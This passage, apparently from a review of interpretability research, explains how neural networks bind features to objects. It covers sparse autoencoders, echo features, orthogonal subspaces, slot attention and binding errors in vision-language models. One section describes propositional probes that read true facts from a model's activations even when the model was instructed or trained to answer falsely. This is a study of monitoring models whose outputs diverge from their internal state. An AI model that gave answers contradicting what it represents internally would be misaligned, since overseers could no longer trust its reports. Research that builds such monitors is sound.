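A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict, for example, whether red is present. Training requires labels, so a probe can find only what researchers already thought to look for.

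A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Dz

The columns of D are the feature directions, which together form a dictionary, and b is a fixed offset. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while penalising the use of many features at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that this rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, not the recovery of a particular structure.

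Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, analysed what could happen to these methods if models combine features into structures. One way to store an ordered pair of objects in a single activation is

r = x + Ay

Here x describes the left object, y describes the right one, and the matrix A moves the right object's features to new directions. If red has the direction v on the left, it has the direction Av on the right. For a random A in a large space, these directions are nearly perpendicular, so an autoencoder would probably learn them as two separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies echo features. The autoencoder's dictionary for red, blue, square and circle would then have eight entries instead of four. The active features would show which color goes with which shape, but the dictionary wouldn't show that two of its entries both represent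 red.

If the two directions are close together, the dictionary could omit the pairing instead. Suppose v and Av have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. A single "red" feature halfway between them captures 95 per cent of the squared length of each. The pairing depends on the other 5 per cent, which an autoencoder with a limited dictionary may leave as reconstruction error. If the directions were at right angles, a shared feature would capture only 50 per cent, so adding a second feature would reduce the error much more.

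Wattenberg and Viégas call structure that these methods miss "dark matter". Binding vectors may be an example. They only need to differ from one another, so their values could be effectively random from one text to the next, leaving no consistent feature to find. Compressed tensor products are also difficult, because 1,000 features can form a million pairs. An autoencoder may learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare.

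Echo features could also make a good probe a poor tool for changing a model's behaviour. Suppose each token's activation contains its own features plus a copy of the previous token's, moved by A. A probe for toxic language might learn only the copied direction, Av. Removing Av would leave the original direction, v, in place, and v might affect the next word more than Av does. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. Linear probes could read the carries for each digit, but pushing activations along the probes' directions didn't change the carries correctly. Echo features could cause this, but so could a probe that reads information the model doesn't use.

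### Looking for copies in real models

Wattenberg and Viégas called their arguments conjectural and suggested a test. If one linear transformation matched many redundant features with each other, that would be strong evidence of echo features.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) ran a test close to this one in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and studied three language models and three sentence-embedding models. They fitted a linearly transformed tensor product to each model's activations, with words as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. From this fit they built a sparse autoencoder with a separate feature for each word in each role, so "actor as subject" and "actor as object" were different features.

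The constructed autoencoders explained 92 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. Zhang and McCoy also measured how often a feature was more active when its word had the right role than when it didn't. The rate was 95 to almost 100 per cent for the constructed features and 73 to 98 per cent for those of an ordinary autoencoder trained without labels. Probes for the subject and the object, built from one shared set of word vectors, were about as accurate as probes trained separately.

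A good fit alone doesn't show that the copies are related. In the experiments where Zhang and McCoy edited a model's activations, each word vector had 128 entries, while the sentences used only 82 different words. The word vectors can therefore all be linearly independent, which lets the transformation assign any direction to each word in each role. The fit would show that the subject, verb and object make separate contributions that add up, but the two directions for "actor" could be unrelated. Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of word and role out of the training data. The fitted model generalised to them, which it could do only if the roles shared some structure.

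Duplicate features in an ordinary dictionary are harder to interpret, because the penalty for using many features can also split one feature into several. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" feature that breaks into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) notes that a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several more specific ones. Two features for "actor" are therefore evidence of binding only if one responds to actors as subjects and the other to actors as objects across many different sentences.

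### Superposition without binding loss, and the reverse

Many models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions can't all be orthogonal, so reading one feature picks up some crosstalk from others. Superposition works well when few features are active at once and their directions are nearly orthogonal. It is a different problem from von der Malsburg's "superposition catastrophe", which is the loss of binding.

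The original four-unit example loses binding even though it has no feature superposition. Red, blue, left and right each have their own unit, so the four feature directions are orthogonal, but the two scenes still produce the same activity.

A two-unit code can have superposition without losing binding:

| Object | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Blue on the left | −1 | 0 |
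| Red on the right | 0 | 1 |
| Blue on the right | 0 | −1 |

Four features share two dimensions, and red and blue on the same side point in opposite directions. The code still distinguishes the two scenes, since red on the left with blue on the right gives (1, −1) and the swapped scene gives (−1, 1). Sharing dimensions works here because an object on the left can't be both red and blue, so those two features never have to be active together.

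Adding dimensions reduces crosstalk from superposition because the feature directions can spread out, but it does not restore the pairing in a factorised code.

### Why features might form orthogonal groups

In the two-unit code, the features for each side share a line, and the two lines are orthogonal. Small networks trained by the AI company Anthropic sometimes developed a similar arrangement, with features in mutually orthogonal groups. Jermyn (2022), in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, explained this as a trade-off between how many pairs of features interfere and how badly.

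Suppose a model has to fit 1,000 features into 100 dimensions. If it gives them random directions, nearly every pair overlaps slightly, with a typical cosine of 0.1. If it puts 500 features into one half of the dimensions and 500 into the other, 250,000 pairs become exactly orthogonal, about half the total. The features in each remaining pair share only 50 dimensions, so their typical cosine rises to 0.14.

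The better arrangement depends on how the penalty for an overlap grows with its size. If the penalty is proportional to the overlap, splitting reduces the total by about 30 per cent. If it is proportional to the square, the total hardly changes, and if it is proportional to the fourth power, splitting roughly doubles the total. Jermyn likewise found that separate groups are best when the penalty rises more slowly than about the square of the overlap, and a single group is best when it rises faster. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that features can form many orthogonal pairs without dividing into groups. The argument also treats all features alike, so it doesn't predict which ones will share a group.

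In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) propose that features share a subspace when they can't occur together. If the previous word is "the", it can't also be "cat", so these two features can overlap without being confused. Features that often occur together interfere more, which creates pressure during training to make them orthogonal. Huang and Hahn trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. They split the features into two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The network put the groups in orthogonal subspaces of five dimensions each.

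### Finding the groups without labels

Huang and Hahn's method, called neighbor distance minimization, looks for these subspaces using only a model's activations:

1. Rotate the activation space and divide its coordinates into blocks.
2. Within each block, measure the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances as small as possible.
4. Merge two blocks if knowing the activity in one still reveals a lot about the other, and repeat.

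The two-unit code shows why this could work. Along each original axis, the four possible pairs of colours fall on two points, 1 and −1. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the pairs fall on three points along each axis. The correct division clusters the data in each block more tightly, so neighbours tend to be closer.

In the small network, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model in which other researchers had already traced how certain information is used. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured whether the effect on the answer was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to near 1 (highly concentrated), the method averaged 0.71 across five tests, each for a different kind of information, compared with 0.56 for groups of sparse autoencoder features and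 0.21 for random subspaces. The average combines three measures, and on the simplest one the autoencoder groups did better than the method on two of the five tests, including the one for the name of a sentence's subject.

One test concerned the previous token's identity. A subspace for this identity works like a role, with the token as its filler, so the method can find some bindings without being told what to look for. But orthogonal groups don't always preserve binding. Johnston and Freedman pointed out that if one group holds colours and another holds shapes, there is still no record of which colour goes with which shape. The method also can't show that a model's own subspaces are orthogonal, because it only considers orthogonal divisions.

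Models may not need separate subspaces to distinguish roles. In r = x + Ay, if x can point in any direction and A is a rotation, Ay can also point in any direction. Both objects then use the whole space, and only their individual feature directions are nearly orthogonal. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that a model's channels for different information may overlap in this way, with no clear boundary between them.

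### Propositional probes

When the paired words are at separate tokens, a reader can combine ordinary feature probes with a test for matching tags. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Peru" from the activations of Tulu-2-13B. The method has three steps:

1. **Find the features.** Separate linear probes look at each token for a name, country, food or occupation. Each possible value has its own direction, and the probe chooses the one with the largest dot product, or none if all are below a threshold.
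2. **Compare the tags.** A binding similarity measures how well the activations at two tokens match within a 50-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions.
3. **Form the statements.** Each country, food or occupation goes with the name that has the highest binding similarity.

To find the subspace, Feng and colleagues first moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, which removed the binding. They then calculated how small changes to the names and countries would together affect the probability of a correct answer, and kept the directions with the largest joint effect.

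Feng and colleagues trained the feature probes on simple English sentences about two people, then tested the method on similar sentences, short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. Each text contained six facts. The table shows how often the probe recovered all six without mistakes, and how often the model gave all six when asked about them. In some tests, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." In the last test, they had trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly.

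| Text | Condition | Probe: all six correct (%) | Model: all six correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | Normal | 97 | 100 |
| Stories | Normal | 55 | 93 |
| Spanish stories | Normal | 26 | 40 |
| Simple sentences | "Opposite" instruction | 98 | 7 |
| Stories | "Opposite" instruction | 55 | 4 |
| Spanish stories | "Opposite" instruction | 24 | 6 |
| Spanish stories | Trained to answer wrongly | 9 | 0 |

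A single mistake counts as failure here, even though the probe often recovered most of the facts when it missed some. A more lenient score divides the number of facts the probe got right by the number of distinct facts in its list and the true list combined. The probe scored 0.99 on this measure for simple sentences, 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish stories. After the model learned to answer wrongly in Spanish, the probe still scored 0.68, while the model's own answers scored 0.

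When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the score for simple sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Random pairing would give about the same score, since with three correct facts and three wrong ones, the two lists would share three of nine different facts. Some of the errors in Spanish came from the feature probes rather than from binding. The food probe, for example, found exactly the right foods in only 58 per cent of texts.

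In a third test, the texts stated the gender of two people with different occupations. The model's answers were less accurate when the text contradicted a stereotype. The binding similarity showed the same bias, but much less strongly. This suggests that stereotypes affect both how the model pairs the words and how it answers afterwards.

### What a correct reading establishes

When a probe finds the correct pairing in the activations but the model's answer is wrong, the model must have gone wrong at a later step. But this doesn't show that the model is hiding a belief. In the "opposite" test, it was following an instruction to give the opposite of a fact, which it could hardly do without representing the fact.

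Reading a pairing from activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Feng and colleagues tested whether it does separately, by exchanging the contents of the binding subspace between two names or two attributes. The model's answers then followed the new pairing, even in texts with three people. The similarity measure was less reliable, and in one example it didn't clearly distinguish the second person from the third.

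The probe's pairings also partly reflected order of mention. Some texts introduced two friends, Alice and Bob, and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". On these texts, the probe got both countries right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random pairing and 0 for pairing by order. In most failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. When Feng and colleagues required a different person for each country, accuracy rose to 76 per cent.

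The method can find only the kinds of facts its designers chose. It looks for 16 countries and treats any country it finds as someone's country of residence. Unlike the cells described by Dai and colleagues, it couldn't separate where people were born from where they live.

A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* probed Llama-3.1-70B for the contents of seven boxes and found no consistent record of all of them at the final token. Each object was in only one box, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right 86 per cent of the time.

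A low score is equally hard to interpret, because the probe may be too simple or may be applied to the wrong token. Huang and colleagues prove that a probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the true uncertainty about the objects. An imperfect probe therefore tends to underestimate how much the activations reveal about them. But to isolate binding, they subtract the information about features, which they estimate with another probe. If that probe misses some of the feature information, the calculation counts it as binding.

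## Binding features to objects in vision models

When an image model reduces a whole picture to one vector, it can lose information about which colour goes with which shape. Keeping a separate vector for each part of the picture prevents this loss. But an object usually covers several parts, so the model also has to group the parts that belong to the same object.

### One vector for a whole picture

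A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of small squares, called patches, and gives each patch its own token. Attention then passes information between the tokens, as it does in a language model. The model can represent the whole picture with one vector by averaging the patch tokens or by using an extra summary token that gathers information from them.

If the code at each patch is factorised, as in the original four-unit example, averaging the patch tokens loses which colour goes with which shape. A picture of a red square and a blue circle then has the same average as one of a blue square and a red circle, although the individual patch tokens still differ.

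Huang and colleagues used their measure of binding information to compare the summary token with the patch tokens in DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. Each test picture contained 18 of 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. The table shows the share of information about which objects were present that each probe recovered. The last column covers only the information that a list of features leaves out.

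| Tokens | Probe | All object information (%) | Part beyond the features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 92.2 | 94.1 |

A quadratic probe can multiply activations, which a linear probe can't, and almost none of the colour-shape pairings in the summary token could be read without multiplication. The quadratic probe did nearly as well when it was restricted to scoring each object by the dot product of a colour reading and a shape reading. This restricted probe would work if the token attached matching tags to "red" and "square", though Huang and colleagues didn't look for tags.

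A better probe might recover more from the summary token, so 48.5 per cent is a cautious estimate. The result also depends on the pictures. In scenes where objects partly hid one another, a pooled vector from the same model held 45 per cent of the information beyond the features when the camera was low, and 59 per cent when the camera was high and the objects overlapped less.

### Captions with swapped colours

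CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a single vector. Training makes the vectors for an image and its caption similar, and the vectors for mismatched images and captions dissimilar.

Researchers soon found that CLIP treats captions much like unordered lists of words. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) credit this finding to Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023). The usual test gives CLIP a picture and two captions, a correct one such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chooses the caption whose vector is more similar to the picture's. When Koishigarina and colleagues repeated the test on three sets of artificial pictures, CLIP scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

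They then trained linear probes on each encoder separately to predict an attribute of a particular object, such as the colour of the cube. All the percentages below are for scenes with two objects.

| Pictures | CLIP picks the right caption | Image probe correct | Text probe correct | Right caption after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple solids) | 56 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
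| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes not tied to a side) | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

A probe could be right about half the time using only information about which two colours were present, so the fair baseline is higher than the 12 or 25 per cent that Koishigarina and colleagues give for random guessing. They also trained encoders only to list the features in a scene, and probes on these still scored 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. Encoders can therefore preserve some pairings even when their training doesn't require it, but CLIP's own encoders preserved more.

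The last column of the table tests why CLIP fails to use these pairings. Suppose the pairing moves the image vector by +p or −p, and moves the text vector by +q or −q, with both p and q perpendicular to the rest of the content. The similarity scores of the right and swapped captions then differ by

2(p · q)

If p and q are perpendicular, the captions get the same score, even though each encoder encodes the pairing. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the text vectors. CLIP then chose the right caption at least 94 per cent of the time. The transformation also raised the cosines between the weights of the image and text probes from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78. These cosines compare the two encoders, not two objects in one picture.

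The transformation corrects the problem less fully on ordinary photographs, where it raised accuracy on the swapped-caption part of the SugarCrepe benchmark from 62 to 74 per cent. It also made the model slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects. The pairings themselves weaken as scenes become more crowded. The image probe's accuracy fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent as Koishigarina and colleagues added objects.

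### Orthogonal concepts are not separate objects

Models such as CLIP do represent different kinds of feature in nearly orthogonal directions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what properties a model's vectors need for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. For example, a classifier that learned "cat" from cats on sofas should recognise a cat on the moon.

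For concepts with two values each, they prove that a picture's vector must be the sum of one part per concept, and that the shifts caused by changing different concepts must be orthogonal. The argument assumes standard training, which leads each classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. It also assumes that a classifier gives the same probabilities whichever permitted set of examples it was trained on. Let δ₁ be the shift in the vector when colour changes and δ₂ the shift when shape changes. Under these assumptions, the colour classifier's weights point along δ₁. A change of shape must not affect its output, so δ₁ · δ₂ = 0.

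Uselis and colleagues then examined CLIP, the similar SigLIP family, and the DINO family. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. A sum of separate parts explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation that mattered to the classifiers. They trained classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others, and models that fitted the sum better were more accurate. Because this correlation is between accuracy and fit to the sum, it doesn't show that models with wider angles between concept directions generalise better.

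The result also doesn't concern binding, because the theory gives each picture one value per concept and, as Uselis and colleagues note, leaves out how attributes attach to objects. Adding such vectors for two objects would produce a factorised code, which loses which colour goes with which shape even when "red" and "square" are at right angles. The relevant angle for binding is between red on the first object and red on the second, which the study didn't measure.

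### Slots that compete for the picture

In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) divided the binding problem into three parts. Segregation is working out which parts of the raw input form an object. Representation is keeping each object's features separate from those of other objects. Composition is using the objects to draw inferences or plan actions. They argued that neural networks of the time did all three poorly, largely because training fixes how information flows through a network, whereas binding has to change with each scene.

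Slot attention builds the first two parts into a network. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave the network a small set of vectors, called slots, that compete to represent the picture:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors that include their positions.
2. Each slot starts as a random draw from the same learned distribution. Identical slots would receive identical updates and never separate.
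3. Each slot produces a query, and each location produces a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant, scores how well the slot matches the location.
4. At each location, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
5. Each slot takes an average of the values, weighted by its share of each location.
6. A small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot, and steps 3 to 6 repeat. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

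The competition comes from step 4. If a location's scores are 3 for one slot and 1 for another, the first slot gets 88 per cent of that location and the second gets 12. Ordinary attention would instead make each slot's weights add up to 1 across locations, so both slots could concentrate on the same object.

Slot attention can learn to separate objects without labels. A decoder turns each slot into a separate image with a mask and combines these images, and training compares the result with the original picture. Locatello and colleagues scored the masks on a scale where 100 is a perfect grouping of the objects' pixels and 0 is the score expected from random grouping. Slot attention scored 98.8 on scenes of simple solids, 91.3 on overlapping flat shapes and 99.5 on Tetris-like blocks, after they excluded one failed run on the blocks. A plain network in place of slot attention scored 60, 60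 and 25 on the same three sets.

All slots share the same weights, so a colour can have the same code in any of them, and what the network learns about one slot applies to the others. The objects stay separate because each slot is its own vector. Joining the slots into one long vector would put them in orthogonal subspaces, as with the tokens of a language model. The design avoids the trade-off between binding and generalisation by using more units for each extra object.

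Natural images are harder to divide into objects. According to *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025), existing methods rely too much on low-level features and can't adjust the image network while training the slots. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes several successors. SAVi and SAVi++ extend slots to video by predicting motion and depth, and DINOSAUR reconstructs the features of a pretrained DINO model instead of the pixels.

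### Do vision transformers group patches without slots?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether ordinary vision transformers learn segregation by themselves. They trained a probe to decide whether two patches, with vectors x and y, belong to the same object. Its score before conversion to a probability is

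xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b

W₁ and W₂ project the patches into a smaller space, where their dot product measures how well they match. Attention compares a query with a key in a similar way.

On photographs of everyday scenes, the probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time for DINOv2-Large, 84.2 per cent for a model trained on labelled pictures and 82.9 per cent for CLIP. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent. A model trained to fill in missing patches reached 76.3 per cent, so the signal depends on the training task, not on the architecture alone.

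Li and colleagues also made a picture with four identical cars and subtracted the vectors of matching patches. The differences between one car and each of the other three formed three separate clusters along three principal components. The cars therefore had distinct codes in few dimensions. But separate clusters needn't be at right angles, and they didn't measure the angles between objects. The cars were also in different places, and the method includes location in the binding signal, so it can't be used to distinguish a tag for an object from a tag for a place.

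Shuffling the binding part of the vectors among patches lowered a measure of how well the model outlined individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2. Replacing the binding part with the average for the patch's true object raised the measure to 37.0. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that binding improves performance on other tasks.

Patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answers change with distance d and fitted the curve

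P(same object) = ae^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on a second set of photographs, the probe's average probability of linking two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The length scale λ was about 5.5 patches, and the floor c was about 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve. The floor alone doesn't show that the model links distant parts of an object, because the probe might link equally distant patches of different objects just as often.

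The probe also partly tracked object class. It was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even when Singal matched the distances. A simple measure of similarity between patches showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The signal seems to reflect both nearness and class, and is least reliable for two similar objects side by side, where binding errors are most likely.

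### Location as a tag

A vision-language model passes the patch tokens to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, uses an object's location to retrieve its features. They showed the model a grid of six objects and had it complete a caption that described five of them. At the last token, the middle layers represented the position of the object missing from the caption, and later layers represented its colour and shape.

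Copying activations between pictures identified two groups of attention heads. The first, mostly in layers 18 to 21, computes the position of the object to describe. The second, mostly in layers 21 to 27, uses this position to find the correct patches and copy their features.

Assouel and colleagues tested whether position acts as a tag by showing a model pictures of four objects and asking for the colour of one shape. They calculated the average difference between the attention keys at two positions, then added it to one object's patches and subtracted it from the other's. Making this change in the layers with retrieval heads led the model to report the other object's colour with 93 to 99 per cent effectiveness, depending on the positions. The change had far less effect in earlier layers.

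These position tags work like the binding vectors in language models, except that they encode an object's location instead of its order of mention. The same shift works for objects of any colour or shape, which suggests that the tag is added to the content. As in the language-model experiments, the method can't show whether the tags are orthogonal. Assouel and colleagues trace the model's binding errors to failures in these steps, and report that correcting the heads' outputs can restore the right answer.

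### Counting, search and illusory conjunctions

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 tests from research on human vision. All four always found a green circle among red circles, even with 50 distractors. When they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects grew.

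They also asked the models to describe scenes containing sets of three objects such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that combined these features wrongly might report a yellow X, as people do in illusory conjunctions. The models made more errors when a scene contained more such sets. But the error score counted every difference between the true and reported lists of objects, so it included omissions and misread features as well as wrong pairings.

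Counting is weaker evidence about binding. The models counted accurately up to about five objects and did much worse from six onwards. They did worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape. Swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so those errors are more likely to come from failing to tell the objects apart.

Showing pairs of objects in three separate images instead of one raised GPT-4v's accuracy at listing all their features from 85 to 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 100 per cent with one image, so even in 2024 the models differed in this ability.

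In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such errors inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar vectors, as in a factorised code. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with that expected from a factorised code and at 0.63 with that expected from a purely conjunctive one. During search, the model attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to other distractors.

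They then trained two versions of the model, one that answered directly and one that first wrote down the coordinates, colour and shape of each object. Both learned to find a single target among 50 letters almost perfectly. When the test pictures contained more targets, which should have made the task easier, only the version that wrote down the objects remained accurate. After training on pictures with up to ten objects, it could also count 11 to 15 objects, whereas the direct version's accuracy fell to zero for larger counts. On real photographs, both versions performed poorly even with the numbers of objects they had trained on.

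Pointing changed the model's attention to the picture as well as its written output. In Molmo-7B, which was already trained to point, attention in layer 19 moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. Replacing the attention for one object with that for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. This resembles the serial attention in Treisman's theory. But the written list also stores each colour beside its shape in separate text tokens, so the model no longer has to recover every pairing from the picture.

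Haputhanthri and colleagues obtained similar results with Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5. These models have at most 12 billion parameters, so the experiments don't measure how often the leading models of 2026 make binding errors. The training also used automatically generated lists of coordinates for each task, which Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt would be practical for a wide range of tasks.
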